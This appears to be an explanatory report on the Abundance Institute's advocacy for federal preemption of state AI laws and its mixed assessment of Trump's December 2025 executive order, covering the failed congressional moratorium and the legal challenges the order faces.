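# The Abundance Institute's support for Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

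## What is the Abundance Institute, and what had it sought before the order?

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that his administration considers onerous. The Abundance Institute, a policy nonprofit in Utah that favours light regulation of new technology, welcomed the order. Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, called it a stopgap until Congress acts. Chilson had been asking for federal limits on state AI laws since at least March 2025, first by advising the White House and then by supporting a proposal that failed in Congress.

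### The institute and its people

Chris Koopman, a lawyer by training, founded the institute and is its chief executive. He previously directed the technology policy programme at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, and then led a research centre at Utah State University, according to *Christopher Koopman*, a staff biography from the Center for Growth and Opportunity. In *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, a University of Utah profile, Koopman described the institute as an advocate for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". It then had a team of 12 and planned to begin with AI and energy. In late 2024 the institute's website listed shaping public policy before a technology goes mainstream as one of its methods. That helps to explain its interest in state legislatures, which had begun to write AI laws while the technology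 was still new.

The institute is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donations to it are tax-deductible, according to its fundraising page, *Abundance Institute*. Siviq's *Civic Intelligence*, a directory of nonprofit tax filings, lists one filing for the institute, from 2024, with revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. Those totals do not show who gave the money, and federal law does not require a public charity to publish its donors' names.

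Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist. His witness biography for a House hearing, *About Neil* (2025), lists him as a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law; the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* gives the title as "acting chief technologist". He then led technology policy and related grant-making at Stand Together, a philanthropic network, according to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson*, before working at the same Utah State centre as Koopman. The industrialist Charles Koch founded the network's affiliate Stand Together Trust, according to the trust's *Why we exist*. Chilson's work at Stand Together does not establish that Koch money supports the institute.

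### Preemption, and the requests of March 2025

The institute's campaign centered on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved the subject for federal regulation. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but a president's policy is not federal law for this purpose. Only a federal statute, or a rule that an agency validly issues under one, can displace a state law. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, but it can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, such as which lawsuits to bring or how to exercise discretion over grants.

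Courts can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even where Congress has not legislated. One ground is the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits states' power to discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce.

On 14 March 2025, Chilson and Josh Smith, the institute's energy policy lead, asked for nearly all of these tools at once in response to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. Their response, *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson and Smith, 2025), gave their own views and not necessarily the institute's. They counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February and expected over 1,000 by the end of the sessions. Colorado had already passed a broad AI law that, in their view, nobody knew how to implement.

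Chilson and Smith's first proposal was an "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order". It would declare that the country should have one light-touch regime for AI, and would tell agencies to publish guidance on when a state's AI rules would cost it federal money. They named funding from the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet networks. The order would also give projects in AI-friendly states priority for federal permits, exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that hindered their contracts, and have the FTC send comments to state legislatures on how their bills would affect competition. Separately, they wanted the Attorney General to prepare a brief and a strategy to support private lawsuits under the Dormant Commerce Clause.

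They did not expect executive action to be enough, and in the same document they urged the administration to seek preemption from Congress. One option was a statute limiting developers' liability for damage that other people cause with general-purpose models. Another was a safe harbour, under which developers who followed light-touch practices would be exempt from other state and federal requirements. They also suggested a "right to compute", which would require governments to show a compelling interest for any limit on the private use of computing power.

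The December order likewise relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal money, so Chilson wanted an order of this kind well before one existed. The resemblance does not show that the institute helped draft it.

### The ten-year ban in the House

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" for AI in 2024, and on 3 April 2025 he put the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). He wanted to block new AI regulators, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms and confusing state rules that obstructed a national market. House Republicans wrote a broader provision, which would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee approved it on 14 May as part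 of a budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May.

This first version of the moratorium covered laws already in force. States had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to a Stanford count cited in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). In California alone, the moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 pending proposals. The carve-out (the state laws that a preemption proposal leaves in force) was for general-purpose laws, such as those on fraud, privacy or consumer protection, that apply whether or not AI is involved. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, stressed that carve-out. But it also described the measure as a pause on new AI-only rules, which understates its reach because it also barred states from enforcing existing ones.

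On 19 May more than 140 organisations, including unions, civil rights groups and the software developer Mozilla, asked Congress to reject the provision. They called it a "total immunity provision" in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), whose signatories were headed by the advocacy group Demand Progress. They argued that a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public. They also listed harms that states were trying to address, such as sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, biased decisions in healthcare and nonconsensual deepfakes.

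Chilson replied point by point in an online thread the next day. He also mentioned a rival letter that "we led", so the institute was probably organising support for the moratorium as well as commenting on it. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of *WIRED*, set out Chilson's main argument in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). Chilson argued that the moratorium would not affect civil rights and privacy laws, ordinary tort liability (the duty to pay for harm one wrongfully causes) or general consumer protection. The company in the signatories' example would therefore still face civil liability in most states, and possibly criminal liability.

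The argument is persuasive when AI is just a new means of doing something already illegal. Illinois, for instance, amended its human rights act to stop employers from using AI tools that infer an applicant's race from a postcode, but racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal. Lichfield granted Chilson this point but objected that such a general technology may make possible harms that no existing law covers. Voice cloning is a plausible example. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites Tennessee's 2024 statute against unauthorised AI copies of musicians' voices, the first of its kind, as a law that a federal freeze might have prevented.

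Chilson conceded that the moratorium might block some state laws that require companies to tell customers they are talking to an AI. He proposed that states rewrite those laws to make all similar systems, AI or not, disclose their key characteristics. A state would then have to regulate more products to keep a rule it already had. The signatories had also argued that regulators need some information about how an AI system works before they can enforce even general laws against its owner, so leaving those laws in place does not answer their objection.

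Lichfield's own position was in between. He supported a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain how developers build AI, but wanted states to remain free to legislate on how people use it, which is what most state AI laws concern.

Colorado's AI law was the best example for the moratorium's supporters. In a passage that AEI quoted, Chilson complained that the law was so broad that legislators had to exclude calculators and spellcheckers, but still covered them whenever they become a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the law, also backed the federal moratorium.

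### Two Senate versions

The House text could not survive in the Senate as written. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, and the Senate's Byrd Rule bars such bills from including provisions that are not mainly about the budget. In May, the state securities regulators' association, NASAA (2025), had objected to the moratorium as a non-budgetary provision that would hamstring state policymaking for a decade.

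Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving funding. The committee's 5 June text kept the ten-year period but tied the ban to $500 million of new BEAD funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The commerce secretary could withhold that money from states that limited or regulated AI models, so a state willing to forgo it could keep its laws. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the provision after the committee clarified that the condition did not apply to the programme's original $42 billion.

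Opposition still grew. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, from the law firm Covington, lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states as opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared the exemptions were too narrow to save state laws protecting recording artists and laws against child sexual abuse material.

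Over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed on a third version, which cut the period to five years and widened the carve-out. States could enforce generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Such laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

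Lawyers disagreed about that phrase. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that it would lead to litigation and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Chilson told Reason that the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive. The two views are partly compatible. The named categories gave Blackburn more than the earlier Senate text had, but the burden test would have given any company grounds to challenge a particular law in court. More than 130 organisations remained concerned and said so in a 30 June letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

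The institute supported the measure throughout. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes it, along with Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the National Association of Manufacturers. The list dates from the end of June, so it very probably concerns the moratorium.

### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on 30 June, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

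Opponents of the moratorium took the tally as a true measure of senators' positions. The privacy group EPIC titled its announcement *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups had been key. Chilson disagreed, describing the vote as a procedural move by Republican leaders in a post reproduced in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog essay by an opponent of the moratorium. By his account, Blackburn's reversal had confused their side just before the vote on the whole budget bill, and the leaders wanted a unanimous result to restore unity and signal that the tally did not reflect senators' actual positions, but Tillis's vote prevented unanimity. Chilson wrote that the opponents' win had been "really close".

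He was almost certainly right that the tally does not measure opinion, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision. The essay's author also accepted this explanation. It is harder to judge whether the win was close. Republicans held 53 seats. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, three Republican defectors would have tied the vote on the amendment to strike it, and a tied amendment fails. A fourth defector would have removed the provision. A reporter counted three likely defectors that night, which supports Chilson. But the conservative activist Mike Davis was already saying there were more, and leaders would have had little reason to stage a show of unity if they had expected to win the vote. The moratorium probably lacked a majority by then, perhaps by only a few votes.

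If Chilson was right, a better-prepared bill might still pass. He told Reason that the outcome was disappointing but not surprising, and that Congress still had "a job to do to establish a federal framework". Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House committee where the moratorium began, also promised to keep trying.

### The second attempt, and the leak

In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules. Koopman and Chilson defended the idea in *Trump's AI Action Plan needs support from Congress*, published in the Washington Examiner, arguing that AI is inherently interstate commerce, like railways or telecommunications. But their main demand was for Congress to pass a comprehensive preemption statute. They called executive plans and orders "short term plays" unless Congress funds them, and predicted that courts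 would enjoin any executive overreach before it took effect. They named the autumn defence authorisation bill as one of the few remaining bills that could carry the plan.

The institute also backed Cruz's next proposals. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes it among supporters of his framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies seek temporary relief from federal rules. Chilson and Smith had suggested a broadly similar federal sandbox in March.

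In November 2025 supporters of preemption in Congress tried to add it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because it passes every year. The coalition against them had grown to more than 250 organisations, according to Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress Don't Ban State AI Laws*. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote in her 26 November *Letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (2025) that 80 per cent of American adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. As she reported it, the finding shows support for rules, but not a preference for state rules over federal ones. Congress again dropped the provision, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

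Matsui's letter also targeted a planned executive order, because the White House was no longer waiting for Congress. On 19 November, while Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, the press had obtained a draft of the order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Trump signed the final version, under its milder title, 22 days later.

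## What did the institute welcome in the order, and what did it doubt?

Chilson welcomed the order as a whole but doubted several of its parts. His fullest response is *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, a section-by-section post he published in his newsletter within days of the signing. The evidence that the institute welcomed the order comes from that post and his remarks in the press, as there appears to be no formal institute statement on it and no public comment by Koopman.

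Chilson wrote that the order "is not a silver bullet". He liked it because it would discourage states from passing the worst AI laws and because it treated executive action as "a bridge to legislation, not a substitute for it". He wrote that the order would succeed if it turned an abstract debate into one about concrete legal and political trade-offs. That is a low standard, since the order could meet it without any state law being repealed or struck down.

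### A stopgap that preempts nothing

The White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with Trump's complaints that fifty sets of state rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct in other states. Section 2 sets a policy of sustaining and enhancing US dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Chilson's entire comment on this policy statement was "This is based", internet slang for approval. In its March comment to the White House, the Abundance Institute had already "strongly" supported the goal of AI dominance, which Trump had made national policy in January 2025.

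Most of the order's provisions target state AI laws that go against this policy. Chilson called these "conflicting State AI laws." In preemption law, a state law conflicts with federal law when, for example, nobody can obey both, but Chilson used the word for any state AI law that goes against a presidential policy, even if the law is valid. Federal officials decide which laws fit the description.

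Chilson stressed that the order "CREATES NO NEW PREEMPTION". He also described it as a stopgap, and the text supports this, since Trump justified acting against state laws only "Until such a national standard exists".

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, was much more sceptical of the order but agreed on this point in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). He also warned readers not to take the order's title at face value. He argued that advocates of preemption had begun to say "federal framework" because the public prefers that idea to stopping states from legislating, and that the order's main goal was to get rid of unwanted state laws.

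### Lawsuits and a list of laws

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge conflicting state AI laws in court. It could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on some other ground. Chilson pointed out that the Justice Department could already bring such cases. The order made a particular office responsible for bringing them, but that office would still have to persuade a court that each law was unlawful.

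He thought the threat of a lawsuit from the task force could have a chilling effect on AI legislation even if the task force went on to lose, because a state has to pay for its defense either way. He wrote that this was "the point". In his view, imposing vague and unworkable restrictions on AI companies had until then cost states almost nothing, and now they would have "a reason to think twice".

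This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that the Justice Department must win in court. A judge can protect a lawful statute only if the state passes and defends it, and a legislature might drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit. A sound law may cost as much to defend as an unsound one, so the threat of a lawsuit could deter good laws as well as the "bad" ones in Chilson's title.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the same mechanism in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* and concluded that the order seemed intended partly, if not mainly, to burden states with the time and expense of litigation. Chilson's opponents largely agreed with him about how the task force would work, but they regarded the deterrence he found useful as intimidation.

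Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a company might challenge a mandatory safety report as compelled speech. Chilson saw "really interesting questions" there for First Amendment lawyers.

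A state with a law on this list can lose federal money, and the law can be referred to the task force. The list also determines the timing of an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Chilson expected governors to lobby the Commerce Department on behalf of their own laws. The secretary may also name state laws that promote AI innovation, which Chilson thought could later help exempt them from preemption by Congress.

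### Conditions on federal money

Section 5 has two parts. The first gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD non-deployment funds, the broadband money that states do not spend on building networks. The second told all agencies to assess whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting law could then keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law during the grant period.

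Chilson and Smith had proposed this use of BEAD money in March, but Chilson now called the broadband condition one of the "more legally risky areas" of the order. He reasoned that large telecommunications companies receive this money from the states and might sue if the government applied the condition aggressively. That argument fits the construction grants better than the non-deployment funds, which do not pay for networks, and states seem more likely to sue than the companies.

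He did not know how much broadband money was at stake. Bullock cited an estimate of more than $21 billion, about half of the programme. The Senate's final versions of the moratorium threatened only states that accepted new funding, but the order threatens the non-deployment funds of any state with a law on the list.

Chilson suspected that the amount affected in the other agencies' grants was not "massive". Most agencies would not want to disrupt their existing programmes and might resent the extra work, so they had reason to keep the affected amount small. He expected "a relatively low-impact provision", but he said this after discussing these grants and may not have been including the broadband money.

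Bullock thought Section 5 could affect state legislation more than any other part of the order. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars in grants each year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. He agreed with Chilson that most of these grants would probably be safe. But a state might give up a bill for fear of losing its money or waiting years for it, even if it would eventually win in court. He expected this to affect Republican-led states most, which have political reasons to avoid a fight with the administration and, in some cases, depend heavily on broadband funds. Chilson considered how much money agencies would withhold, but not how legislators would respond to the risk, so he probably understated the provision's effect.

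### The FCC inquiry

Chilson was most openly sceptical about Section 6. It directs the FCC, which regulates communications by wire, radio and satellite, to begin a proceeding within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list. The FCC must consider whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Chilson noted that the FCC does not have to adopt a standard. He expected a Notice of Inquiry, in which an agency asks whether it should start writing a rule. Even so, he thought the FCC would be "a strange place" for such a standard and questioned whether it had the legal authority.

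Other supporters of preemption had the same doubt. Bullock quoted Lawrence Spiwak, whom he described as a staunch supporter. Spiwak called trying to stretch the Communications Act to cover state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Act gives the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Chilson nevertheless looked forward to commenting on the inquiry.

### The FTC's deception theory

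Section 7 contains the order's most original legal idea. It gave the FTC chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models.

If a state requires a company's model to give an untruthful answer, the company can obey only by deceiving its customers, which breaks federal law. Since the company cannot obey both laws, the federal law prevails.

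Trump's example was Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, which he said might force models "to produce false results". The law would have required developers and deployers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race. Colorado replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

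For example, a developer might sell banks a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. If its most accurate scores led a bank to reject one racial group more often, the developer might adjust them to avoid liability in Colorado. Under the theory, if it still sold the scores as its best predictions, it would arguably be deceiving the bank. The FTC used similar reasoning in its proposed policy statement of July 2026. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the agency argued that Colorado's law could lead a company to suppress a correct result to avoid a disparate outcome, and that complying with the state law would be no defence against a federal deception claim.

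Chilson had dealt with "many dozens" of Section 5 cases at the FTC and had never seen anyone use the law this way. Still, he wrote, the theory "doesn't strike me as obviously wrong". He guessed that companies would cite the policy statement when defending themselves against state laws. He also noted that the argument might apply well beyond AI, to California's cancer warnings and to environmental labels that, in his view, probably require companies to distort the truth. A court could be cautious for that reason, because accepting the theory might endanger many ordinary consumer protection laws.

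A false statement breaches Section 5 only if it is material, meaning that customers would have acted differently if they had known the truth. Chilson then asked whether Section 5 therefore preempts a state AI law only where the deception the law requires is material, which would narrow the theory considerably. The deception in the loan example is probably material, because the bank might have lent to different people. But if a state law made a chatbot slightly less accurate on a point that affected no customer's decision, the company could obey both laws.

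The FTC's proposal suggests that the answer is yes. The proposal keeps the materiality requirement, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that federal law preempts a law like Colorado's only "to the extent it conflicts". On that reading, Section 5 would block particular applications of a state law and leave the rest in force.

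Bullock's more basic objection was that nothing in Colorado's original law seemed to require an untruthful output. The law covered only *unlawful* discrimination, so it could require a false result only where some other valid law already did. In the loan example, the developer already had to deal with the disparity if civil rights law prohibited it, and Colorado's law did not apply if no other law did. A cautious company might still feel pressure to adjust its scores, but Colorado's law would not require it to.

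The developer could also avoid deceiving the bank by disclosing that it had adjusted the scores. Bullock made this point in December, and the FTC later accepted much of it. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency wrote that a company may be able to avert deception through truthful statements about its model's aims. If so, the company can usually obey both laws, which removes the conflict the theory depends on. Chilson called his comments "very early thoughts", and his materiality question was a good one, but disclosure is probably the bigger problem for the theory.

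### How different was the leaked draft?

Chilson told the magazine Reason that the signed order was "rhetorically less polarizing and legally more watertight" than the leaked draft (*Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order*). Bullock called the two versions "virtually identical" in substance. The news site Transformer published the full draft, and the LessWrong forum post *Rumored Trump EO* transcribes it. The table compares the main provisions.

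| Provision | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criticises AI laws in Colorado and California | Criticises only Colorado's law; calls for action with Congress |
| Task force | Challenges state AI laws | Challenges state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Commerce Department list | Laws that conflict with the purpose section | "Onerous" laws that conflict with the one-sentence policy; may also name laws that promote innovation |
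| Discretionary grants | Agencies take "immediate steps" to review them | Agencies review them in consultation with the White House AI adviser |
| FCC and FTC | Same instructions | Same instructions |
| Recommended legislation | No carve-outs | Four carve-outs |

Chilson was right about the rhetoric. In the draft, the White House blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", implying that their backers wanted rules that served their own interests. It also dismissed the concern about catastrophic risk behind California's SB 53 as "purely speculative". That law requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. The signed order mentions neither regulatory capture nor catastrophic risk. Bullock thought this lowered the chance of the administration targeting SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

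The language Chilson valued most was also missing from the draft, whose purpose section did not mention Congress or describe the order as temporary. His description of the order as a stopgap would have been harder to support from that text.

The legal improvement was much smaller. The task force had a narrower remit on paper, but it could use the same arguments in court. The broadband condition relied on the same statute, and the FCC and FTC provisions did not change in substance. Bullock analysed the draft a day after it leaked, in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), and could reuse most of that analysis for the signed order. The milder wording might help government lawyers if a judge asked about the administration's motives. But both versions carried the main legal risks, including the two that Chilson identified in the broadband and FCC provisions,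 so Bullock's verdict on the law is the more accurate one.

### The carve-outs

Section 8 directs two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but sets no deadline. One is the special adviser for AI and crypto, then David Sacks, who according to Chilson drove the whole effort. The advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. They may also exempt "other topics". The protection for infrastructure laws does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", which Chilson read as leaving room to override some state permitting rules.

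These carve-outs apply only to the recommended legislation. Section 8 does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one and making the state ineligible for broadband money. This was the Center for American Progress's central objection to them. Before the order came out, Sacks said that child safety and local control over data centres "are protected". The think tank argued that the White House could easily have written those protections into the whole order, and chose not to.

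The objection is correct as a reading of the text, and Bullock made the same point. Sacks had promised only that preemption would not reach these laws. The order preempts nothing, so it is literally consistent with that promise, but the promise would not protect a state from a lawsuit. Reason missed this distinction and reported that the order as a whole did not seek to check state laws on the exempted subjects. Chilson's post accurately described the carve-outs as limits on the recommendation, but did not mention that the lawsuits and funding conditions had no such limits.

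According to Bullock, some conservative commentators replied that agencies would leave child safety laws alone. He agreed that the carve-out was a sign of the administration's preferences, but doubted that a policy of leaving all such laws alone would work. "Child safety" is a loose category, and states could reframe or amend many of the laws the White House most disliked so that they fit it.

Chilson wrote that the carve-outs made "crystal clear" that states have an important role in some areas, a point he said supporters of limits on state laws had tried to explain since the moratorium fight. This is partly true, since even the first House version of the moratorium spared general-purpose laws, and Chilson had defended it on that basis in May.

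But Section 8 exempts *AI-specific* state laws on the listed subjects, which the House version would have frozen unless they fell within its exceptions. Under the House version, a state could have prosecuted a chatbot company under an ordinary child protection statute, but a new statute written for chatbots would have been at risk. Child online safety became a named exemption only in Cruz's late-June deal with Blackburn, and it was still subject to the burden test. The leaked November draft had no carve-outs. Supporters of preemption had always accepted some role for the states, but they added protection for child safety laws late and under political pressure.

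## Why did critics object to curbing state laws by executive order?

Critics objected that Trump was using lawsuits and grants to pursue a result Congress had twice declined to legislate. Some of their arguments were legal, and Chilson conceded more on these than was apparent from the public dispute. Others were about who should govern AI until Congress acts.

### No power to preempt

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Reason that the order was a "set of largely toothless directives" because a president "cannot constitutionally preempt state laws". As Chilson had stressed, the order did not try to preempt anything, so CDT was rebutting a claim that neither he nor the White House had made.

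A better version of the objection concerns the federal agencies' legal authority. In *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), EPIC complained that the FCC was to develop a disclosure standard under "some yet-to-be specified legal authority". Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, cited *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) as a precedent in *Why Trump’s AI EO Will be DOA in Court* (2025). After Oregon's voters allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to patients with incurable diseases, the Justice Department issued a rule that this was not a "legitimate medical purpose" under the federal Controlled Substances Act. The Supreme Court rejected the rule, partly because Congress had not clearly authorised the department to make that decision. Sylvain argued that the government's position on AI was weaker still, since no federal statute comes close to addressing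 state regulation of AI.

The precedent is a serious problem for the FCC and FTC provisions, which depend on reading old statutes broadly enough to cover AI. It matters less for the AI Litigation Task Force, which can argue that a state law violates the Constitution without citing any statute about AI. *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, opposed the order but accepted that a lawsuit could rest on a constitutional provision.

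The department might still have trouble establishing standing, which requires anyone suing in federal court to show a concrete injury of their own. Courts have usually been generous in granting standing when the United States sues to protect federal law, as it did over immigration laws in Texas and Iowa. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), judges may examine standing more closely in an AI case because, by the order's own account, there is no national standard for a state to undermine. The department can reduce this risk by supporting a company's lawsuit, since a company that has to obey the state law has a more obvious injury.

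The Brennan Center and Bullock doubted that the task force would find many unlawful statutes, because AI companies have the money and motive to sue, and a law they have left alone is probably lawful. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but companies may also wait to sue until a law is about to apply to them. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, was challenging Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect.

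The order's allies offered little defence of it on agency power. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* called the order a "welcome development", but warned agencies against using it to expand their powers "without clear statutory authorization from Congress". Sylvain applied the same standard.

### Pigs, melons and the Dormant Commerce Clause

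The task force's main constitutional argument was likely to be the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine aimed chiefly at protectionism. For example, a court would probably strike down a state law that imposed costly safety tests on AI developers but exempted local ones.

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is much harder to challenge. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that the law in effect regulated farming across the country, but they did not claim that it favoured California's own farmers. The Court held that effects outside a state's borders are not enough to make its law unconstitutional.

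State AI laws mostly resemble the pork law, since they apply to any company that serves the state's residents. Critics on both the left and the right shared this view. Jipping and Malcolm (2025), lawyers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that state AI laws apply equally to businesses inside and outside the state. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios in *Why Trump's AI order could crumble in court* (2025) that it was "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of rules about safety, consumer protection and bias.

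Supporters of the order therefore tend to rely on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. The Court struck down the requirement and said that even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In September 2025 Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. It argued that the safety benefits were unlikely to materialise.

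Bullock replied that this was a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature had made the opposite one. The Court in *Pike* had also distinguished Arizona's interest in promoting its melons from safety legislation, where it had long accepted local rules. He predicted that the best-known AI safety laws would survive. That is probably right, though *Pike* still has legal force. In the pork case, four justices would have sent the producers' *Pike* claim back to the lower court to reconsider.

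A different line of cases concerns laws that directly control transactions in other states. Seven months after the pork decision, Judge Patrick Schiltz's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023) blocked a Minnesota law against excessive price increases for generic drugs. The manufacturers' association argued that the law regulated sales wholly outside Minnesota. American Experiment, a conservative Minnesota think tank, reported in *Federal judge halts Minnesota AG Ellison from enforcing new prescription drug price* that the judge found the challenge "highly likely to succeed on the merits". Although California could decide what pork its shops sold, Minnesota could not set the price in a deal between two companies elsewhere just because the drug later reached a Minnesotan.

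This ruling is among the best authorities for the order's supporters, and it would help them most against a state law that dictated how a company trains a model in another state. But *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argued that existing state AI laws do not regulate conduct entirely outside the state that passed them.

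The essay mainly argued that AI companies can tailor their products to each state, as websites now can. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers could not tell which users were New Yorkers, and so would have had to obey New York's law everywhere. Websites can now identify a user's location and adjust what they show. The Supreme Court recognised how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Sylvain admitted that there was "something to" the argument about interstate burdens, but made the same argument in reply.

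*Paxton* was a free speech case, so it supports this inference only indirectly. The answer also works better for some AI laws than others. A company can easily show a disclosure notice to chatbot users in one state, but it cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, and a safety protocol for a model covers everyone who uses it. So supporters of the order have a stronger complaint about laws on developing AI than about laws on using it. The pork case is an obstacle even to that complaint, because the producers also argued that they could not cheaply separate the pigs bound for California, and they lost.

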